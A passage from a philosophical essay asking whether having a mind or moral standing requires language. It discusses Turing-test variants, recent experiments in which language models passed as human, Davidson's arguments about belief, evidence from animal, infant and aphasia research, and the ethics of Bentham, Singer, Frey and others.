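By the mid-1960s this was a common interpretation. The 1964 anthology *Minds and Machines* reprinted Turing's article with one by the philosopher Michael Scriven, who described Turing as extending behaviourism to computers. Logical behaviourism holds that statements about minds are really statements about behaviour. If "thinks" means "can play the imitation game", newborns and animals do not think. Abramson argues that Turing cannot have meant this, since he allowed for thinkers that would lose the game. Turing also spent several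 pages on objections that would be pointless if winning were all there is to thinking, such as the possibility that a machine might perform perfectly and still lack consciousness.

Turing argued that we have no better grounds for denying consciousness to a machine that passes his test than for denying it to other people. We plainly have reasons besides conversation for crediting other people with minds, because parents credit babies with minds long before the babies can speak. If conversation were our only reason, the same argument would count against anyone who cannot talk.

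A being with a mind can fail the Turing test for many reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intelligent machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, and so fails as soon as the interrogator asks whether it is a machine. People can also fail this kind of test. Sociologists have used the same format for two decades to see whether outsiders can pass as members of a community (Segersven and Henttonen 2026, in *Cultural Competence in Context*). In one such study, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, which nobody would take as evidence that they could not think.

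If winning Turing's imitation game were a requirement for having a mind, it would exclude more beings than Descartes's test does. Descartes asked only for words or signs relevant to the subject at hand. An imaginary octopus that talked sensibly about its life on the seabed would pass his test. It would lose the imitation game if it described that life honestly, because a player has to convince the judge that it is human.

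### French's seagull and Harnad's robot

In "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test" (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that Turing's test is a test for thinking as human beings do. He compared it to a test used on an imaginary island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The island's philosophers decide that something can fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Bats and helicopters would fail, because the test is for flying as seagulls do.

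French supported this with what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people are not aware of having. An interrogator might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. There is no correct answer, but people's ratings cluster because they have all heard similar words and eaten similar breakfasts. An interrogator who had surveyed people beforehand could compare the two players' answers with the survey results. French concluded that only a machine that had experienced the world as we have could pass.

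The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites French for the charge that the test is chauvinistic, and answers that the charge is beside the point because Turing never said that only conversationalists have minds. This is a good defence of Turing, but it doesn't help anyone who takes a failed test as proof that there is no mind, and French's seagull example is decisive against them. The encyclopedia also suggests that any two intelligent agents with different languages ought to be able to converse through translators. But a translator could not help an animal that has no language.

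French therefore gives us good reason to disregard a nonverbal being's failure, but no way to show that the being has a mind. His questions are verbal too, and they make the imitation game harder.

In "Other Bodies, Other Minds" (1991), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended a broader version of the test, which he called the Total Turing Test. To pass, a candidate must be indistinguishable from a person in everything people can do, with objects as well as words, so it would have to be a robot. Harnad argued that conversation is only part of what people can do, and that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's ability to recognise and handle the things they stand for.

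Harnad's Total Turing Test requires bodily skills as well as conversation, so anything that fails Turing's test also fails Harnad's. An octopus can do plenty with objects, but it would still fail because it can't converse. A person with complete paralysis might do well in a typed conversation with the right equipment, yet could fail Harnad's test. As a requirement for having a mind, the Total Turing Test would therefore exclude more beings than the original.

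An imitation test could leave out conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on three language tasks and three visual ones (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where attention goes). A being that cannot converse could still have its eye movements or colour choices compared with ours. But to pass, it would have to see as we do. A bee sees ultraviolet but not red, so its colour judgements would immediately distinguish it from a human without showing whether it has a mind.

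An imitation game only works if nobody doubts that the one being imitated has a mind. Beating a human at seeming human is impressive because we already agree that humans think. A robot that passed for an octopus would show at most that it is as likely as an octopus to have a mind, but we wanted to find out whether an octopus has one. Harnad's proposal helps by directing attention to what a body does, but to judge whether a nonverbal being has a mind, we need evidence that doesn't depend on its resembling someone.

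### Language models play the game

For decades programs did badly on the Turing test. That changed with large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) published experiments they had first reported in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

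Some models received only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In a later study, 205 online participants played for fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI over the real person as the human.

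| AI witness | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A rate of 50% would mean interrogators could not tell the machine from the human. They usually recognised ELIZA, so they were not guessing throughout. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human significantly more often than the real people it played against.

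Segersven and Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training text and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026 and let it write its own instructions for seeming human. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is too small to rule out that Finnish judges do somewhat better than chance, and the model had an advantage because it was told how long the human's answer was. In 23 exchanges, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but the model had usually written the colloquial answer, and the judges were right in only two.

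Jones and Bergen found that 61% of games involved small talk and only 12% involved questions about knowledge or reasoning. Some participants judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a player matches the interrogator's idea of a human being and is not a direct test of intelligence.

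These results also bear on French's prediction. Questions about human experience were among the least effective in the American study, perhaps because the training text is full of descriptions of love and of wind on the face. This counts against the idea that a machine must live as we do to answer as we do. But the interrogators did not use French's method of comparing answers with those from a survey. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled climbing slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline.

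### If passing is not enough, is it at least necessary?

Someone who holds that passing the Turing test is sufficient for thought now has an uncomfortable choice. They can accept that GPT-4.5 thinks, at least when told to act like a shy teenager. They can object that the games were too easy, which has some merit, since the judges were not experts and no game lasted hours. Or they can give up the claim that passing is sufficient.

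In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued against the Turing test by describing an imaginary machine, since nicknamed "Blockhead", that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its replies. It would pass the test without any intelligence of its own. Turing's requirement of unpredictability would disqualify Blockhead, but it does not obviously disqualify a language model, because engineers who can inspect every number inside one still can't predict most of what it will write.

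The experiments show that interrogators' verdicts depend heavily on slang, manners and expectations about machines. This makes the verdicts a poor basis for certainty about thought, and they are even weaker evidence of feeling. A model's statements about its own feelings cannot settle whether it has them, because it learned from human writing how people describe theirs. The experiments do not prove that the models lack minds, however, so the models are not confirmed false positives.

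Adding a second condition to the test can exclude more beings, but it cannot admit any that already fail. If a being had to talk and also have, say, a living brain, chatbots would no longer pass, but the octopus would still fail because it cannot talk.

The same experiments also make failing the test look less informative. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games with the persona and 36% without it, yet a paragraph of advice about slang seems unlikely to have given the model a mind it otherwise lacked. Whenever a machine wins, a person also loses, because the interrogator has judged them to be the machine. This happened in 185 of the 254 games that GPT-4.5 played with its persona.

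As long as the share of minds that pass the test stays the same, extra false positives never make failure stronger evidence against a mind. In the earlier example, only five of the 100 beings with minds could speak, and a silent being had about a 49% chance of having a mind. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 mindless beings are fluent chatbots and pass. The failures then consist of 95 beings with minds and 50 without, so the chance rises to about 66%. That figure comes from mixing chatbots and animals in one group, and the existence of chatbots is no reason to think an octopus more likely to have a mind. Other numbers would change the size of the increase but not its direction.

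Doubting that fluent machines have minds gives no reason to think beings who cannot converse lack them. A philosopher who holds that a mind requires language has to show that thought depends on language, and imitation games cannot show that.

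## Can a creature without language have beliefs?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature without language cannot have beliefs, because only a creature able to interpret someone else's speech has thoughts. By thoughts he meant propositional attitudes, mental states directed at a statement that can be true or false, such as believing that it is raining or hoping that it will stop. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that this does not deny animals every mental capacity. A dog could learn tricks and find its way home without believing anything in Davidson's sense.

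The claim that a creature without language cannot have beliefs is less strange given Davidson's theory of belief. He held that a creature has beliefs because it can be interpreted as having them. An interpreter watches what a person says and does, assumes that she is mostly reasonable, and works out which beliefs and desires would make sense of her behavior. On this theory, the best interpretation settles what she believes, and there is no further fact in her head for the interpreter to get wrong. So if no amount of watching a dog could decide between two beliefs it might have, the dog has no definite belief. Descartes had argued only that if dogs could think, they would have communicated some thought to us by now.

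Roskies replies that Davidson's theory does not by itself favour speech. Much of what animals do makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires, and Davidson would not have denied beliefs to a person who merely kept quiet. He therefore needed a separate reason for ignoring everything except language.

### The dog at the wrong tree

Davidson took his test case from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog misses the turn and barks up at the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm agreed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he argued that thinking something does not require bringing the thought to mind. A woman can think that the shops close at six while her mind is on something else. Likewise, the dog can think that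 the cat is in the oak even if it could never bring that thought to mind.

Davidson asked exactly what the dog is supposed to believe. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree? This sort of question has an answer for a person. Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero but may not believe that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. We could find this out by talking to her. Nothing the dog does seems to show that it thinks of the tree as "the oak" rather than "the oldest tree" or "the tall thing by the fence".

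One way to avoid this problem is to say only that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat is up it. The philosopher David Armstrong thought this is all people ordinarily mean. They pick out the tree in their own words and say nothing about how the dog conceives of it.

Davidson answered this reply with a second argument. He thought that to believe anything about a tree, a creature needs many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and can burn. It need not have any particular one of these, but if it has too few, he saw no reason to say that its belief is about a tree rather than something else. He did not see how a dog could show that it had enough of them.

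These two arguments show that it is hard to say exactly what the dog believes, but they do not show that it believes nothing. Roskies identifies a fallacy in the first. Beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, but it doesn't follow that beliefs need sentences. The same reasoning would imply that there could be no birds without aeroplanes, since both have wings. Even if thinking did require something like sentences, they might be internal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thought takes place in an inner code, which a creature could have without being able to speak or understand any public language.

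Experiments could also narrow down the dog's belief. If it barked just as eagerly at a lamp-post the cat had climbed, we would have some reason to stop describing its belief as about trees. Critics object that the second argument proves too much, since no two people share all their background beliefs about anything. A three-year-old can surely think that the cat is in the tree before learning that trees need water.

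In *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), Glock argues that animals can have simple thoughts, but that our sentences fit them awkwardly because words like "oak" and "cat" are connected to other concepts in ways that go beyond anything the animal does. That seems about right for Malcolm's dog, which has some belief about where the cat went, though "the cat went up the oak" reports it in slightly too much detail.

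### The coin in the pocket

Davidson's main argument does not depend on the dog. Roskies reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. If a creature has any propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
2. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If it has the concept of belief, it has language.

It follows that a creature with propositional attitudes has language. The first premise is plausible, because it is hard to imagine a creature that hopes and fears but believes nothing. Most of the dispute concerns the other two.

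Davidson supported the second premise with an example about surprise. A man believes that there is a coin in his pocket, reaches in, and is surprised to find nothing. If he had held no belief about the pocket, finding it empty would not have surprised him. Davidson thought that to be surprised, the man must notice that his earlier belief was false, as well as replace it with a new one. Noticing this means having a belief about a belief. In Davidson's view, a creature that could never notice that it had believed something false would have no beliefs, only ways of responding to its surroundings.

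For the third premise, Davidson reasoned that someone who knows that beliefs can be false must grasp that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks. The only way he could find for a creature to get that idea was by comparing its own view with somebody else's. He called this triangulation. The term comes from a technique that, as Ludwig explains in *Triangulation Triangulated*, finds an object's distance from a baseline indirectly, by measuring things related to it. In Davidson's version, two creatures respond to the same object and to each other, and language is the baseline that connects them.

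Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate the idea with imaginary monkeys that scream and climb a tree when they see a lion. One evening, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a mistake, and if the monkeys develop a response to such mistakes, they have the beginnings of a way to say "that's not true". A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but could never recognise it as a mistake.

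Davidson admitted that he could not show that communication is the only way to get the idea of objective truth, but he had no idea how else a creature could get it. Roskies doubts both that triangulation needs language and that it explains what Davidson wanted it to explain. Two creatures might triangulate without words by acting together on the same object. And before one of them can compare its view with the other's, it must already take the other to be part of an outside world, which is the idea that triangulation is meant to supply. Ludwig also concludes that triangulation gives minimal help with the problem.

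The philosopher Robert Lurz also objects to Davidson's claim that attributing beliefs requires language. Davidson thought that without speech as evidence, nobody has adequate grounds for attributing beliefs. But people attribute beliefs to dogs all the time, with or without adequate grounds. An ape might do the same to another ape, and it could then triangulate even if its attributions were no better justified than ours.

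### One phrase, three meanings

Roskies's main objection is that "concept of belief" changes meaning between the second and third premises. She distinguishes a demanding sense, an undemanding sense and one in between. For each, she asks whether having beliefs requires such a concept and whether such a concept requires language.

| What having the concept of belief involves | Does belief require it? | Does it require language? |
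|---|---|---|
| Understanding that others can hold false beliefs | No, since young children have beliefs before they understand this | Perhaps, though some infant studies suggest not |
| Attributing mental states to oneself and others | Davidson gives no good argument that it does | Apparently not for seeing and wanting; less clear for believing |
| Grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Plausibly | No, since infants and monkeys show signs of it |

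The usual check for having the concept of belief, in the demanding sense, is the false-belief test. In a typical version, a child hears about a boy who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it. The child is then asked where the boy will look for it. Most children under about four name the place where the chocolate really is. Yet a two-year-old who says the ball is under the bed plainly has a belief about the ball. If the test measures the concept of belief, children have beliefs for a year or two before they have the concept, and the second premise, that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, is false.

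The second premise looks reasonable in the undemanding sense, because a creature that can be wrong about the world and correct itself has some grip on the difference between being wrong and being right. But infants and animals appear to have that grip without language, which makes the third premise doubtful in the same sense. The argument sounds convincing if we read the second premise in the undemanding sense and the third in the demanding one. Both may then be true, but the conclusion does not follow.

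### What infants and animals do

The best-known evidence for belief in the undemanding sense comes from looking times, because infants look longer at things they do not expect. The psychologist Karen Wynn tested infants as young as five months, who were more than a year away from speaking. She showed them a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the same screen. When the screen came down, the infants saw either two toys or one, and they looked longer when there was only one. Roskies reports similar results for other small sums and for monkeys, which never acquire language.

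The infants' long looks may not be the same thing as the surprise of the man with the empty pocket. The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a mechanism that would produce surprise without any belief about a belief. It compares two contents, "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket", and when they clash it widens the eyes and directs attention to the pocket. Davidson could say that the infants have only this mechanism and so are not surprised in his sense. That would protect the third premise from Wynn's results, but it would weaken the second. If the mechanism explains how a creature corrects its errors, it is no longer obvious why having beliefs should require anything more.

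Experiments on what one animal knows about another bear on the middle sense. Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) studied low-ranking chimpanzees competing for food with dominant ones. The low-ranking animals went for food mainly when the dominant animal could not see it. This suggests that they keep track of what others see, but it doesn't show that they know what others believe.

Researchers have also tested for an understanding of false belief without asking questions. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) had 15-month-olds watch a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. When the toy changed boxes without her seeing, the infants looked longer if she reached for the box where it really was, as if they expected her to act on her outdated belief. In a 2016 eye-tracking study by Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues, great apes similarly tended to look first at the place where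 a deceived person would search.

This is the least secure part of the evidence. Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing some of the infant findings, and Roskies herself accepts that the infants may be tracking something simpler than belief. An ape might also use the rule that people search for a thing where they last saw it. If the findings hold up, the third premise is false even in its demanding sense.

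Davidson's coin example concerns a creature's view of its own beliefs, which psychologists study as metacognition. In Robert Hampton's experiments with rhesus monkeys (2001), a monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials it could refuse the memory test and take a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not refuse, and they refused more often when Hampton showed them no picture beforehand. Perhaps they knew whether they remembered. A sceptic can reply that a faint memory makes a monkey less inclined to take the test, without the monkey thinking about its memory.

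A 2025 study of chimpanzees comes closer to Davidson's example of the empty pocket. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees evidence about where a reward was, then conflicting evidence. The chimpanzees kept their first choice when the new evidence was weaker than the old and switched when it was stronger. Two further experiments suggested that they were weighing the evidence, not just reacting to the latest clue. A defender of Davidson can still describe this as a refined disposition to pick the right container. But beliefs are supposed to be states that a creature revises in response to better evidence, and these chimpanzees appear to have such states.

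Some thoughts may still be out of reach without symbols. Roskies describes experiments in which untrained chimpanzees could not learn to sort pairs of objects by whether each pair matched, but chimpanzees that had learned symbols for "same" and "different" could. Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow, and the second expectation may well require symbols. Long projects that taught apes signs or symbols do not settle Davidson's question, because he required speakers who express their own thoughts and interpret those of others, and few people think the apes could do this.

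### People who have lost their language

Adults with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually from a stroke or other brain damage, can be tested in ways that infants and animals cannot. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) studied a man whose brain damage had left him with little more than single words. He could not build sentences or reliably understand who did what to whom in sentences he heard or read, but he could still reason about the causes of events and pass tests of whether he understood that another person held a false belief.

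In 2005 Varley and colleagues tested the arithmetic of three men with similar damage. Although the men had severe difficulty with grammar, they could calculate and work through problems with brackets, where the order of the steps matters. They were evidently following structured rules that they could not put into sentences.

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed brain imaging studies showing that the areas which process language are largely inactive while people do sums, solve logic problems or think about what others have in mind. Together with the aphasia cases, these studies make it very unlikely that adult thinking consists of silent sentences in a natural language such as English.

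But the patients had spoken normally for decades before they fell ill. Davidson could say that they acquired the concept of belief by talking to people and then kept it, as someone may learn to swim with a float and later swim without one. The patients therefore refute the claim that a thinker must be able to use language now, but not the claim that a thinker must have learned it once. The second claim can be tested only on creatures that have never had language, such as infants and animals, and they can't take most of the tests the patients took. The evidence they provide against the constitutive claim is therefore weaker, but it is strong enough that anyone who says belief needs language must now give reasons for thinking so.

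### Perhaps nobody could ever know

Davidson can instead be read as a sceptic who claimed only that nobody could ever confirm that speechless creatures have beliefs, not that they have none. Some of his remarks support this reading. In "Rational Animals", he declined to decide whether dolphins, primates, human embryos or politicians are rational. He also described the conclusion of "Thought and Talk" as a proposal that nobody was obliged to accept. When he discussed some imaginary monkeys in 1987, he added that he was not arguing that they lacked beliefs. But he stated his premises about the concept of belief flatly, and the sceptical reading has to treat them as suggestions.

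The sceptic grants that we can predict what a dog will do by attributing beliefs to it. But we can also predict the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying it "wants" to hit the aircraft, and nobody takes that literally. According to the sceptic, only speech can show whether a creature acts for reasons or merely behaves as if it did.

This claim is also about evidence, but it is more pessimistic than Descartes's. He thought that a creature's silence made it improbable that it had thoughts, whereas the sceptic holds that no observation of a silent creature could settle whether it does.

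A standard this strict is difficult to apply only to animals. Davidson gave the example of a person pulling on both ends of a string, who might be trying to break it or playing a game against herself to see which hand wins. If she tells us she wants to break it, her aim becomes clearer, but her words need interpreting too, and Davidson held that some uncertainty remains in every interpretation. If this uncertainty rules out knowledge of a dog's beliefs, it threatens our knowledge of hers as well. Roskies compares the sceptic's demand with a doctor's use of evidence. A rash helps to diagnose Lyme disease even though some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes. Similarly, sensible, predictable behaviour can be evidence of belief without proving it.

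The difference between the strict and sceptical readings matters a great deal to anyone deciding which creatures to protect. Suppose that neglecting a creature with beliefs is ten times as bad as protecting one without them. Protection is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the creature has beliefs is greater than one in eleven. On the strict reading, that chance is zero for a creature without speech, so protection is never worthwhile, however high the stakes. On the sceptical reading, the chance is unknown, and a decision-maker has to estimate it from evidence other than speech.

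In practice, the two readings can still lead to the same treatment. If an official protects only creatures with confirmed beliefs, and the sceptic is right that confirmation needs speech, then every creature that can't speak goes unprotected, including any that do have beliefs. The official would never discover the mistake. It comes from requiring proof of belief before giving protection, and the sceptic's argument doesn't support that requirement.

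### Without beliefs, could an animal still suffer?

Even if Davidson were right on the strict reading, he would have shown only that creatures without language lack propositional attitudes. A dog with no beliefs could not fear *that* the vet will hurt it, or hope *that* its owner will come back. It might still feel pain, because pain does not seem to be an attitude to a statement. Neither the example of the coin nor the argument about the oak concerns whether an injury hurts.

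R. G. Frey, for example, used an argument about belief to deny that animals have interests. The higher-order thought theory of consciousness may also connect thought with pain. It holds that a mental state is conscious only if the creature has, or could have, a thought about that state. If this contested theory is true, and Davidson is right that thought requires language, then a speechless animal's pain is not conscious, and neither is a newborn baby's. Davidson did write that neither a week-old infant nor a snail is a rational creature. He meant that the infant has no reasons for what it does, which is no evidence that it cannot be hurt.

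## Does a being need language to count morally?

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, thought a being could count morally without language. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he asked which creatures the law should protect from cruelty. He wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin is no reason to abandon a person to a tormentor, and that people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs is no better reason. He doubted that reason or speech could mark the line either, since a grown horse or dog is more rational and more "conversable" than a month-old baby. Even if the baby did better, he thought, it would make no difference, because the question is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

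In the same footnote, Bentham accepted killing animals for food because he thought they lack our long anticipation of future misery and that slaughter is usually quicker than a natural death. So he considered language irrelevant to whether a being counts, but thought that a creature's lack of foresight affects what can harm it.

Malebranche could have accepted Bentham's question, whether animals suffer, and answered that they don't. A defender of the language criterion who can't believe that answer has to argue that suffering without language matters less, or doesn't matter in the same way.

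### Pain and the year-old child

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made Bentham's question famous again in *Animal Liberation* (1975). In a passage from the 1990 edition, reprinted by the Animal Rights Library as *Do Animals Feel Pain?* (1990), he argues that nobody can observe another being's pain, even a best friend's, so we infer it from outward signs such as writhing, moaning and avoiding its cause. Mammals and birds show nearly all of these signs. Their nervous systems share an evolutionary origin with ours and respond as ours do, with a quicker pulse and dilated pupils. Nobody designed these animals to imitate pain, as someone might design a robot to do.

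Singer then considers the objection that we can't meaningfully attribute conscious states to a being without language. He grants that abstract thought may need language at some level, but replies that pain is "more primitive" and has nothing to do with language. His counterexample is a year-old child who has caught her fingers in a door. Although doctors long doubted that newborns feel pain, hardly anyone would doubt that this child is suffering, and if she is, then suffering does not require language.

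Descartes replied to More that infants belong to a kind whose adults speak. That may be a reason to believe that a child has a mind, but it doesn't help show that she needs language to count morally, because her fingers can hurt before she can talk.

The inference from outward signs to pain is easier to attack. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, Peter Harrison argued in 1991 that even an amoeba shows pain behaviour, and that evolution would favour such behaviour whether or not the creature felt pain. He is right that these signs don't prove pain. But the same doubts apply to the year-old child, and anyone who believes she feels pain has already accepted this kind of evidence.

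Singer argues that we should give equal consideration to the interests of everyone an action affects. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and an equal amount of pain counts equally whoever feels it. This doesn't mean treating everyone alike, since a pig, for example, has no use for a vote. But on Singer's principle, lacking language doesn't make the pig's pain count for less.

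### Frey's argument from belief to interests

In *Interests and Rights* (1980), the philosopher R. G. Frey attacked the claim that animals have interests at all. His argument has three steps:

1. A being has interests only if it has desires.
2. It has desires only if it has beliefs.
3. It has beliefs only if it has language.

Frey pointed out that oil is good for a tractor, and in that sense is in its interest, but nobody owes a tractor anything. He thought an interest matters morally only if somebody wants something. Wanting involves believing. A collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible, for example, believes that his collection lacks one. On Frey's account, to believe something is to believe that a sentence is true. A cat that believes the door is locked must therefore hold the sentence "the door is locked" to be true, and Frey saw no reason to think that a cat does this. MDWiki's *Raymond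 Frey* records that he said the same of human infants.

Davidson argued that a believer needs the concept of belief. Frey relied instead on a claim about what people believe when they believe something, and this claim is the weakest part of his case. The American philosopher Tom Regan replied in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that beliefs are usually about the world, not about sentences. Someone who believes that there is a snake in the grass is worried about the snake, and a person who speaks only Greek can have the same worry even if the two have no sentences in common.

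Regan also asked how anyone could learn to talk if Frey were right. A child who learns the word "ball" has to notice that her father is holding up the ball and connect the sound with the ball, not with his hand. If she needed language before she could believe these things, she could never start learning it. MDWiki lists this among the standard objections to Frey. A defender could answer that a child first learns words by conditioning, much as a dog learns "sit", and acquires beliefs along the way. This is possible, but conditioning would then have to explain everything a child does before she speaks, including an infant's surprise at a missing toy.

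Frey's account of belief also leads to a regress. On his account, believing the door is locked consists in believing that the sentence "the door is locked" is true. But that is also a belief, so it must consist in believing that a further sentence is true, and so on without end. Frey could stop the regress by saying that accepting a sentence is not itself a belief. But if a person can accept a sentence without first having a belief about it, Frey needs to explain why a cat can't take the door to be locked in some equally direct way.

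Frey accepted that animals suffer, though critics often took him to deny it. In a passage from the book, quoted in *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (KBJ, 2008), he insists that he is not suggesting that animals "can be factory farmed without suffering". He grants that they are conscious, since they suffer, but says they lack the reflective awareness that lets us see our experiences as our own.

This concession weakens Frey's argument more than Regan's objections do. Peter Carruthers, a British philosopher who rejects Singer's conclusions about animals, points out in *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue* (1992), that the idea of pain seems inseparable from the desire to avoid it. An animal that can suffer must then have at least that desire. If it does, either some desires need no beliefs or some beliefs need no language, and one of Frey's last two steps is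 false. Frey could reply that the animal merely has a sensation that makes it struggle. But then he would have to describe an agony that the animal doesn't want to stop, and it is hard to see why that would count as agony.

Even if Frey could defend every step of his argument, he would have shown only that animals lack interests in his sense of the word. A utilitarian could still count their pain as bad in itself.

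### Does an animal know what is coming?

In *Against Liberation* (1991), Michael Leahy argued that animals escape some kinds of suffering because they lack language. *Animal Thoughts on Factory Farms* (Humphreys 2008) reports his argument, which draws on Wittgenstein. Leahy held that a creature must know what it is afraid of to be afraid or distressed. On this view, a cow on its way to slaughter cannot dread dying, even if it sees other cows killed, because it has no concept of death.

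Humphreys answers with the philosopher Raimond Gaita's distinction between practical awareness of death and reflective understanding of it. An animal might recognise that its life is in danger and fight to escape without being able to think about what death is. She compares this to a dog waiting by its bowl at dinnertime, which can expect food without wondering whether it will be chicken or biscuits, or whether there will be any tomorrow. This reply seems right about fear, which needs only a sense of threat. It is less convincing about death, because an animal that runs from a predator may be trying to avoid a bite rather than death.

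Humphreys also suggests that lack of understanding could make suffering worse. People use their understanding of a situation to cope with it, and an animal that doesn't understand can't do this. In *Animal Liberation*, Singer gives the example of a prisoner of war, whose captors can tell him that nobody will harm him if he submits to a search. Nobody can explain to a captured wild animal that it will soon go free, so it can't tell whether the people handling it are trying to kill it.

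So language changes what frightens a being, and can add to its suffering or reduce it. A patient who understands her diagnosis may lie awake over it for months, where a dog with the same tumour would not. But she also knows, unlike the dog, that the injection will be over in a second. Leahy's argument bears on how bad a particular practice is for a particular animal, which has to be worked out case by case. It gives no reason to disregard the pain of the bolt, the crowding or the thirst on the lorry.

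### More weight for those we can talk to

Francis and Norman (1978), in *Some Animals Are More Equal Than Others*, accept that it is wrong to make animals suffer and call modern intensive farming "disgracefully and unnecessarily cruel", but they object to Singer's principle of *equal* consideration. In their view, people may give more weight to human interests because humans are related to one another in ways they are seldom related to animals.

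Communication comes first on their list, followed by economic, political and family relations. They define it broadly enough that it doesn't require words. One party has to start something and the other has to respond, and both must understand that this is what they are doing. A caress can count, and so can a baby's smile in its first weeks. The scent by which a female silkworm moth attracts a male does not count, because the moths share no understanding.

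Francis and Norman think communication matters because it lets people imagine themselves in one another's position and justify their conduct to one another. A person can ask, "How could I explain this to her?" and expect there to be an answer. They argue that we can have only a rudimentary sympathy with an animal, and that anything more is likely to be fantasy. They also argue that people can cheat each other in trade because each recognises the other as someone to bargain with, whereas people normally cannot cheat a cow. They allow exceptions, such as a shepherd working with his dog, and say that such relations would strengthen our obligations to the animals concerned.

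This view ranks most speechless animals lower but doesn't exclude them, and that difference matters more as the number of animals grows. Suppose a person's pain counts ten times as much as an equal pain in a hen. One person's toothache would then outweigh the same pain in nine hens, but not in eleven. Francis and Norman never say how large the extra weight is, and the case for or against a given practice depends on it.

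Francis and Norman's comparison with families also supports less than they need. A parent who can save only one child from a fire may choose her own, but she may not take a kidney from a stranger's child to save her own. Special relations plausibly justify giving more help to some than to others, but most people don't think they justify harming those outside the relationship. Farming and animal experiments harm animals, yet Francis and Norman conclude that, because human interests have special weight, there is no adequate reason to refuse to kill animals for human purposes.

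They have a separate argument about killing, in which language matters more. A being that can use tenses can think about the future, and so can form projects that death would interrupt. Most animals, they argue, have no such projects, so a painless death deprives them of nothing they were hoping for. The evidence that this kind of thinking needs language is weaker than it was in 1978. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans saved tools they would need hours later. A young baby has no projects either, yet its death seems a very great loss to the baby, not just to its parents.

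Francis and Norman also raise an awkward case for their own view. We can't talk or trade with people in the remote future, and our family ties to them are distant. We have no family ties at all to "civilizations not yet encountered, on this or other planets". Francis and Norman answer that they are not denying obligations to such beings, whose interests could count for something even if they counted for less. They would not necessarily object if those obligations turned out no stronger than our obligations to animals. But an unknown civilization could discount human interests on the same grounds. Giving extra weight to human interests may therefore be a way for one group to favour its own members, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the group has a lower moral status.

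### Rules that rational agents would agree to

Contractualists hold that morality consists of the rules that rational people would agree on under suitable conditions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own sex, race, wealth or talents. They would not choose rules that favour white people, since any of them might turn out to be black.

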